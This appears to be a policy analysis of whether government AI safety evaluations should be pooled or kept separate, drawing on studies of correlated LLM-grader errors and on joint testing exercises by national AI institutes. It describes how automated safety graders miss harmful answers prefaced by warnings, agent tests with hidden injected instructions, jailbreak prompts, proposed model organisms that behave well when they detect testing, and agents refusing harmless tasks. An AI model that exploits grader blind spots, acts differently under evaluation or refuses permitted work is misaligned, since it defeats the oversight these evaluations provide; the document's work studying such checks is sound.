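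Redundancy still helped in the experiment. A single program failed on average in 0.07% of cases, while groups of three, voting by majority, failed in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in only about 0.0001% of cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached much the same view in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*. They found that separate versions improve reliability somewhat, but that experts disagree about how much, and that it is hard to measure how dependent the versions in a particular system are. Separate AI evaluators probably also bring a gain, but one well below what multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest.

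### When evaluators use AI models as graders

An evaluation can produce more answers than people can read, so evaluators often have a language model grade them. The evidence suggests that using graders from different companies does less than one would expect to keep two institutes from making the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found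 the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. As models used as graders improve, they will make fewer errors, but they may share more of those that remain.

Graders also favour models that resemble them. In one of Goel and colleagues' comparisons, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model only 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrate weaker models, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it too. They also underrate stronger models, because they can't recognise a correct answer that they would have got wrong. Frontier models may well be stronger than their graders. If a new model gives correct and dangerous chemistry advice that older models can't recognise as correct, every evaluator that grades with an older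 model may mark the advice as useless.

Using a panel of graders does not remove the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above (which Kohli credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling) the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using only the best model from each family slightly lowered the effective number of judges, because the best models failed on the same hard items.

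Newer and better models show the pattern more strongly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of answers, taken from a dataset for safety training, they were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. Weaker open-weight models made more errors, but the average correlation between a frontier model's errors and an open-weight model's was only 0.07 on the first set.

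To see what this could mean for safety tests, we need the chance that two graders both fail on the same answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give it in terms of the graders' error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two institutes each use a strong grader that wrongly passes 10% of harmful answers. If the graders' errors were independent, both would pass the same harmful answer 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, that rises to 6%. If one institute switched to a weaker grader that passes 30% of harmful answers, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the other grader's, the figure would be 4%. The pair would therefore miss fewer harmful answers with the weaker grader, even though it is worse on its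 own, provided someone reviews every answer that either grader flags. This assumes that the correlations Hossain and colleagues found also hold for grading harmful answers, which nobody has shown.

Choosing a different grader may not help either, because the formula depends on error rates as well as correlation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. In one experiment, they read the models' internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity.

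Using a different type of software may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", another kind of automated judge. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) provides some evidence of variety, reporting that several automated safety graders agreed only moderately on whether an attack had got past a model's safeguards. But graders can disagree often and still share their worst blind spots. One likely blind spot is unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models were generally poor at spotting such advice, and better at spotting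 explicit harm such as violence. If they are also poor at spotting subtle unsafe laboratory advice, it would belong to the hard fifth for every evaluator that relies on such graders.

Human judges seem to be more varied than models. Kohli estimated that human panels of about the same size were worth four to six independent judges, roughly twice as many as the model panels, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable. An evaluator can therefore have specialists read a sample of answers. The sample should include answers that the grader marked harmless, because any dangerous answers it missed will be among them.

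Similar models may cause the same problem when evaluators use them to think up attacks or search for dangerous uses. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Two institutes that each ask a leading model for a thousand ways around a safeguard could easily get much the same list.

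### How to measure shared misses between evaluators

These figures all describe computer programs or AI models, whereas an evaluator is an organisation. Its staff choose tasks, read transcripts and follow up odd results, so two evaluators may well differ more than their graders do. But developers often give evaluators the same faulty or restricted version of a model, which makes the evaluators more likely to make the same errors. No published study appears to have measured ρ between AI evaluators, such as CAISI and UK AISI, or how often several of them miss the same danger.

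The joint tests so far don't show how often both institutes miss the same danger, because nobody knows which dangers both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. Missed dangers could be estimated in the same way from the overlap in what the institutes found, but the method assumes that each institute's chance of finding a danger doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In the example with the hard fifth, two evaluators facing 100 dangers would each find 80, and 73 of these would be the same. The standard calculation, 80 × 80 / 73, gives a total of about 88 dangers. The evaluators would have found 87 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed one when they had actually missed 13.

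To measure properly how often evaluators miss the same danger, researchers would need models whose dangers are already known. They could train hidden abilities or weaknesses into open-weight models, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. One model might drop its safeguards only in a particular language, another might complete a hacking task only when it has a debugger, and a third might behave well whenever it can tell it is being tested. The set should also include models with nothing hidden, so an evaluator cannot score well by flagging every model.

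Several evaluators would then test all the models separately, with the same access and working hours, and without knowing how many dangers there were. The researchers would record which evaluators missed each danger, so they could calculate each evaluator's miss rate, ρ for every pair, and the share of dangers that every evaluator missed. They could also repeat the test with every evaluator using the same software or the same grader, to see how much each adds to the shared misses. A pooled team with the same total hours should test the models as well, because a low ρ would not show that separate evaluators are better if the pooled team found more dangers.

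The study would have to be fairly large. With 20 planted dangers, two evaluators who each miss 20% would have about one miss in common if their errors were independent, and two or three if the same fifth of the dangers were hard for both. That difference is too small to detect reliably. With 100 dangers, they would have about 4 misses in common in the first case and 13 in the second. Testing so many models to the usual standard would be very expensive, so the first studies would probably use small models and short tests. Their results might not carry over to a month-long assessment of a frontier model.

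Planted dangers are also limited to those researchers have thought of, and evaluators with similar training are likely to have thought of them too. The study would therefore tend to underestimate how often evaluators miss the same danger, perhaps badly. It would help to collect dangers that were discovered only after a model's release and identify which evaluators had tested that model and missed them. Evaluators could do this now with their existing records if developers let them share the results, though it would still leave out dangers nobody has found yet.

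## The case for pooling expertise, access and money

Separate evaluators can be a poor use of resources even when they make different mistakes. People who favour one joint assessment argue that expert staff, classified knowledge, time and access are all scarce, so three evaluators with a third of each resource would do worse than one evaluator with all of them. They add that having fewer testers means less work for developers and fewer opportunities for theft, and that a single measurement lets governments compare models fairly.

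### Who wants a single assessment

In February 2025, Scale AI reached an agreement with US AISI under which developers would test a model once and share the result. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive. Scale sells testing, so it would gain from this arrangement. The partnership published its first benchmark 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's head of policy told the outlet that the company could repeat the exercise "over and over again across any domains that they care about", while the government would interpret the results.

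Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a single American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would write the tests, and federal agencies and the national laboratories would help run those related to national security. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved sound, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Outside auditors could help, but everyone would rely on something close to a single verdict.

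OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's idea, as Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested a similar one about a month earlier, according to SiliconANGLE. His co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that he saw a consensus emerging in the industry. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

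Most of these supporters run companies that the body would test. They may well want better testing, but a single tester would also save them trouble, and Hassabis expects industry to supply most of the money. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) compares this funding to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the firms they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. With a single evaluator, a developer's money could compromise the only verdict, rather than just some of many.

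### Experts and money

Few people can build good tests of frontier models. Duffy, Nguyen and Tabassi call talent the scarcest resource and say it is increasingly concentrated in private companies. Nguyen and Tabassi have held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST. Governments struggle to compete for this talent. UK AISI's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offers £65,000 to £145,000. It requires a security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years. In the United States, the Washington think tank IFP puts the full cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year.

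The table compares Britain's spending with CAISI's current funding, the funding it has requested and the amount IFP thinks it needs. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the requested amount comes from NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026).

| Evaluator | Money per year |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff | £66 million |
| CAISI in 2026, including part of a loan | about $15 million |
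| CAISI in 2027, as requested | $28 million |
| CAISI at the least useful size, by IFP's estimate | $26 million |
| CAISI equipped for all its tasks, by IFP's estimate | $84 million |

CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 technical staff at $350,000 each if CAISI spent it on nothing else. Congress may give it more. FedScoop reported that in July Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need.

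CAISI's budget also gives a rough upper limit on the average cost of an evaluation. It completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about 18 months after its first test with UK AISI. If it spent $10 million to $15 million a year, that comes to $375,000 to $560,000 per evaluation. The average is probably lower because the money also paid for standards and other work. Individual costs must also vary, with a month-long assessment costing far more than a quick benchmark run.

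Building tests costs more than running them. IFP's $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and tracking progress in AI. If three countries each build a biology test, they pay for much the same work three times. IFP expects a finished test to last for many years, which seems optimistic. Hassabis would update the tests every quarter to keep up with the models. If tests do need updating that often, countries will have to keep paying to develop them, and sharing the cost saves even more.

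Evaluators also need money for computing. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) varied how many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) an AI agent could use on each task. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Suppose three evaluators test a model on this attack, and each can afford 10 million tokens per attempt. All three would report that the model can't finish it, and their agreement would look like confirmation. If they pooled their money, they could give the model 30 million tokens and might find that it can.

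Evaluators can avoid some of this without merging. They can make fewer but longer attempts at the hardest tasks, and UK AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the result is clear and directs computing power to where uncertainty is high. But an evaluator with little money may not be able to afford even one long attempt.

The shortage of experts is a weaker argument for a single body than it looks, because a joint government team can't hire everyone. Some specialists can't get a clearance, and others won't work for a government or would rather stay at a university. If their employers lost access to models, there would be fewer testers overall. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for many private auditors, partly so that the public does not depend entirely on governments' skill and capacity. It also accepts that one organisation may lack the range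 of skills an audit needs, and suggests that auditors form consortia or subcontract.

One government employer also exposes all its experts to the same political decisions. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about the pause in CAISI's public reports. If CAISI had been the only evaluator, that pause would have ended all public reporting.

### Classified knowledge

Governments know things about weapons and enemies that nobody else does. A university chemist can tell whether a model's advice is correct, but may not recognise that one dull-looking step solves a problem that held up a secret weapons programme for years. IFP expects the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help write CAISI's tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because they have expertise that CAISI lacks. CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States,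 points out that developers lack it too.

This is a good reason for governments to take part in testing, but not for them to do all of it. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearances use secret intelligence to help evaluators improve their tests, without writing the tests itself. For example, a cleared official might tell a nonprofit to look harder at how a model helps purify a chemical, without saying which weapons programme had trouble with that step. The results would come in three versions: ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government.

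An evaluator without a clearance can't run a test whose questions are secret, so a joint government assessment seems hard to avoid for such tests. It could cover only the tasks that need secrets, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may expand beyond them, because governments tend to classify more and more when nobody sets a limit at the start.

Secrecy also limits who can join. Britain and the United States share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so their institutes can probably pool much of their classified work. Other governments would often have to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence, and CEPA reports that governments around the world don't want to depend on classified American assessments. Classified knowledge is therefore a stronger argument for pooling within one government or between close allies than for a single assessment that every country relies on.

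### The weeks before release

Hassabis's plan and the White House's order both allow up to 30 days for testing before a model goes to its next users. Separate teams could each use the full 30 days by testing at the same time, but they would not benefit from each other's discoveries. If someone on a joint team finds in the first week that the model works much better with a particular debugger, the whole team can use it for the remaining three weeks. Separate teams would each have to discover this themselves, and some never would.

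Separate evaluators could share their findings halfway through, but they would then lose some independence, because all of them might follow the first team's lead and stop looking elsewhere. One compromise is to work apart for the first two weeks, record the findings, and share everything for the rest of the month.

Preparation may matter more than pooling. According to CEPA, UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week of Anthropic's decision not to release the model. That would have been very hard if it had started building its tests that week. A sound conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues note, because developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software. Even a perfect joint assessment in the month before release would therefore need later tests to back it up.

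### The burden on developers

Every evaluator needs a contract, accounts, instructions, and someone at the company to answer its questions. The number of evaluators is growing. CEPA counts new institutes in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China, and a Japanese-led G7 safety project, in addition to the original members of the International Network. It warns that companies could face overlapping tests and conflicting standards. A large developer could probably cope with ten government testers, but a company of 50 people would have to take engineers off other work, possibly including its own safety testing.

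Much of this burden is paperwork, which evaluators can share while still reaching separate verdicts. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each outside tester. They recommend standard terms, mainly to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the same terms would also save everyone time. A developer could also prepare one test version of a model, with one set of instructions, for all evaluators. The drawback, as o1 showed, is that a fault in the shared version or instructions would affect every result.

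### The risk of theft

A model without safeguards is worth stealing, especially before its release. Suppose three evaluators each have a copy, and each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen is then about 3%, compared with 1% if a single joint team had one copy.

That assumes thieves would try no harder to steal from the joint team, but they probably would, because it would hold every developer's unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues expect such a body to become one of the world's highest-value targets for espionage. If that made a break-in three times as likely, the joint team would lose its advantage. But it might also be able to afford much better security than three small evaluators could, so either arrangement could turn out to be more secure.

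An evaluator doesn't always need a copy of the model, because it can send its tests to one that stays on the developer's computers. A thief who broke into the evaluator's office might then steal a password but not the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the evaluator's team inspect more sensitive material at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. These arrangements make it safer to add evaluators, though each extra password still gives attackers another possible route to the model. Evaluators' own test environments can also fail, and UK AISI reported changes to the security of its environment in October 2026.

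### Comparable results

An evaluator that gives many models the same tests can find patterns that would be missed if the models were tested separately. Clark says UK AISI ran 70 cyber tests on open-weight and proprietary models and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If one institute had tested the open-weight models and another the proprietary ones, each with its own tasks, nobody could have told whether the gap was shrinking.

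Scale and CAISI's benchmark, DualChem, shows the same advantage. Scale ran its 600 chemistry questions, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, on about 30 models. The best answered roughly two-thirds correctly. The researchers were surprised that the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. This finding is much more convincing across 30 models than it would be from one, where it might be a quirk.

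But a consistent test can still give misleading results. UK AISI had measured progress in cyber skills with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and found that the length of task models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. When the researchers raised the cap to 50 million tokens, the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The old scores were comparable with one another, but they understated how fast models were improving. If every government had used the same cap, they would all have underestimated the trend.

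UK AISI found the problem in its own method, so a single evaluator can correct itself. In March, however, UK AISI and Irregular had both found that models scored higher with larger limits. UK AISI had allowed more tokens, and Irregular had allowed more turns.

### When an extra team is worth its cost

A simple formula shows how the savings from pooling compare with the benefit of different methods. Suppose governments can pay for N test runs in total and want to know how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task. They divide the money equally among k teams, each with its own method, and average the teams' results. Setting up a team costs as much as c runs. Individual runs vary by σ (sigma), and the methods' systematic errors vary by b. Both are standard deviations, measured in percentage points. Then:

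expected squared error = b²/k + σ²/(N − kc)

The term b²/k is the error from the methods. One team might use a weak agent that makes the model look worse than it is, while another uses tasks that are too easy. More teams help cancel these errors out. The other term is the error from chance, which grows with every extra team because its setup costs leave less money for runs.

The table gives the expected squared error for 100 runs, with each team using 20 runs for setup. σ is 40 points, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail test that the model passes one time in five.

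| Spread between methods (b) | One team | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 24.0 | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 5 points | 45.0 | 39.2 | 48.3 |
| 10 points | 120.0 | 76.7 | 73.3 |

If the methods hardly differ, one team is best. Adding a second team starts to reduce the error when b reaches about 3.7 points, and adding a third does so at about 8.9. At b = 5, going from one team to two lowers the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) only from 6.7 points to 6.3. At b = 10, the typical error is about 11 points with one team and 8.6 with three.

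A larger budget favours more teams. With 200 runs instead of 100 and b = 5, four teams would be very slightly better than three and clearly better than one. So the case for pooling is strongest where budgets are smallest. Using fewer runs for setup also favours more teams. If shared software and standard contracts halved setup to 10 runs, three teams would be best at b = 5 even with the original 100 runs.

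The most important assumption is that the methods' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the first term becomes b²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With b = 5 and ρ = 0.5, adding a second team raises the expected squared error from 45.0 to 45.4. Shared software can make extra teams cheaper, but it can also make their errors more alike.

The formula also assumes that the methods are right on average. If every method underestimates the model by 10 points, this adds 100 to the squared error however many teams there are. Splitting the money can cause such an error, for example if none of the three teams can afford long enough attempts at The Last Ones. The formula also applies only to estimating a number, and a government that wants to avoid missing a danger might prefer to act on the most worrying result rather than the average.

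A joint team could use two methods itself. Suppose that contracts and access account for 5 of the 20 runs' worth of setup costs, and that a joint team pays for them only once. With b = 5, its error would be 37.1, slightly lower than the 39.2 of two separate teams. But if its members settled on a single method, the error would rise to 45.0. In this example, the joint team would gain less from sharing contracts and access than it would lose by settling on one method.

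The best number of teams depends heavily on how large b is in practice. Suppose a model scores 70% on a reasoning test with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to that model. If two neutral evaluators had produced these scores, b would be about 21 points, and three teams would be best in the example above. But one setup was deliberately adapted to the model, so the gap is weak evidence of how much two neutral evaluators would usually differ.

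UK AISI's token caps are a real example, and closer to a neutral choice. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours. Two careful evaluators could easily have picked different caps and reported very different results. Averaging the two results would give eight hours, which is a worse estimate than 14, because a model that can do 14 hours' work with enough tokens is just as dangerous even if it fails with fewer. Once evaluators understand why their results differ, they should usually adopt the better method instead of averaging. But they have to notice the difference first, and that is more likely if they didn't all start with the same cap.

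## What joint government tests have found so far

Apart from the parallel tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the main joint government tests are three exercises by the International Network and an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI. The network's members ran their exercises to learn how to test together, so the exercises' most useful results concern the tests rather than the models.

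### Three institutes test Llama

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD2.0 asks questions about short passages, including some that the passage can't answer, so it shows whether a model makes things up. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but this mattered little because the pilot was a rehearsal. They used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as software platforms.

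On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two settings, which were how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and the limit on the length of the model's reasoning. If the limit cuts off a solution before its last line, the software finds no answer and marks the question wrong.

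Singapore first marked 10.1% of the answers wrong, but more than three-fifths of those errors came from the test rather than the model. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The British team apparently used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

Singapore's original score of 89.9% was plausible enough that a team working alone could easily have published it without noticing the fault. The institutes found it because they had run the same test separately, and they could explain the error because they then shared everything. The pilot therefore supports both running tests separately and cooperating closely afterwards.

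On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 with the UK's prompt, which had basic instructions and no examples. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's, which added four examples. It scored 82.7 with the US prompt, which had no examples but told the model to reason first and gave more detailed instructions that the US had spent extra time improving. The standard deviation is 4.7 points, close to the level at which the earlier cost formula slightly favoured two teams over one. But as with the token caps, the highest score is a better guide than the average to what the model can do.

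Only the US ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The test itself may have caused some of that gap, because the American team gave the model examples of reasoning in English even when the question was in another language. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, included those speakers. Singapore and Japan led the main part. The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language, though some languages had only part of it. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model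 to bypass its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, and an AI model graded the answers. Each institute then had people check the answers in the languages it knew.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Surprisingly, though, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

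The automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between people and the automated grader |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Most often, the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical issues but also explained what the test would need. The grader rated this acceptable, while the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. The grader in the earlier chemical-weapon example made the same mistake.

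The reviewers also caught problems that a central team might have missed. Canada's institute, which judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, found that some prompts no longer described anything wrong. One involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Helping with this request is legal there, but a grader applying a single global rule might mark it as a failure.

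Human reviewers made mistakes too. Some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had few reviewers to check one another's work. Vij and colleagues based their figures on one run per language, after repeated trial runs in a few languages had given consistent results. Small differences between languages therefore mean little, but a disagreement of 15% or 19% is too large for a few careless reviewers to explain.

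The UK led a smaller part on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, the public set of hacking challenges that US AISI had used on Sonnet and o1, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated tasks to see whether the language changed the results. This time the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made reviews faster and reduced the work needed afterwards to reconcile the results.

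Using a single British setup was faster, but the members could not check its scores against those from another setup. A fault like the one in the pilot would have lowered every score, and someone would have had to find it in the transcripts.

### Agents with tools

The network's largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on hacking.

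Singapore's part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group had harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated.

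Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that, as judged by people, one agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These rates are much lower than those in the multilingual exercise, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some failures were the testers' fault. For example, a safe agent could fail if a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool that looked it up.

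Two AI models graded every attempt, and people then graded the same attempts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI grader disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% across languages. The AI graders were usually too lenient. For example, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. One grader noted that an agent had started a harmful task, but then recorded the attempt as an outright refusal.

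Errors of this size could change a verdict. If the disagreement rate were 23% and every disagreement came from leniency, an agent that people passed on 46% of tasks would appear to pass 69%. The real distortion would be smaller because the graders were not always lenient, and in Mandarin both were stricter than people. A correction that works in one language could therefore make the results worse in another.

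Agreement between human reviewers and AI graders had looked much better in the multilingual exercise, probably in large part because single answers are easier to judge than agents' long records. Some reviewers in that exercise may also have gone along with the AI graders' verdicts, which appeared in the main sheet they filled in. That would have made the AI graders look more accurate than they were. After feedback from the exercise, Singapore moved the verdicts out of the main sheet to avoid influencing reviewers.

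### Changing one setting at a time

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open-weight models that Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F. They used Cybench and an easier set of 79 challenges called InterCode. The version of Cybench came from CAISI, though the United States did not take part in the exercise. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and programs. The three institutes then changed one setting at a time.

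Most changes mattered less than the testers expected. Changing the prompt had no significant effect overall, and neither did removing a tool, because the models usually found a workaround. The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference. Model E solved about 68% of InterCode but only about 11% of Cybench. Two evaluators could therefore report very different figures for a model's "hacking ability" without either making a mistake.

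Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. UK AISI's short summary says that Model F declined instead, which looks like a mistake, since the scores in the full report show the decline in Model E.

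The test of token limits produced a sound result that later became out of date. Model E used up its tokens on about 81% of the Cybench attempts it failed, so the limit seemed too low. But doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because the model was often repeating a plan that had already failed. The lower limit was enough for these two models. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and its later tests with 50 million tokens showed that it did not.

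The testers also found many faults in the tests. They searched the transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of a technical fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on InterCode and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one challenge referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". That mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another challenge, the test environment could not download a file that an ordinary browser could reach, and both models failed all ten attempts.

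These faults probably lowered the scores, though they did not make every task impossible and a better model might have worked around them. The three institutes might not have noticed the faults if they had only compared their results, since the same wrong file name would have misled the model in London, Brussels and Canberra. Pooling helped here because staff from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU AI Office shared the work of reading transcripts, which one small institute might not have had time to do.

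### Who ran the models

The nine members that took part in the agent exercise did not each carry out a separate evaluation. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of all three exercises and noted what each institute had done. In each exercise, the leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The table counts exercises, including those in which a member ran only a small variation of its own.

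| Institute | Exercises it led or helped to lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's part grew over time. In the multilingual exercise, it checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. For the agent exercise, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. France was the only other member outside the leading institutes to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role, so national income can't fully explain who ran the models.

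Automated grading of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had expertise in Kiswahili but no recorded control over the graders. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member of the network. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring. That would also give the network more separate runs to compare.

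Reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record doesn't mean that Kenya or Canada never ran a model. The documents don't show whether the two countries chose their roles or had no alternative. They also don't show that the division of work caused the poor grading. A simpler cause may be the graders, since one grader's developer claimed support only for English. That grader would probably have done badly in Kiswahili whoever ran it, though an institute in charge of its own scoring could have replaced it.

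Singapore ran the main fraud tests, while France and South Korea tried variations. Three members ran the agents in the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Whatever the reason for this division of work, the other members' names on the report are good evidence that more people looked at the results, but not that more people repeated the tests.

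### The common guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into its first guidance, presented in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* is non-binding advice for third-party evaluators and covers automated capability tests that use existing benchmarks.

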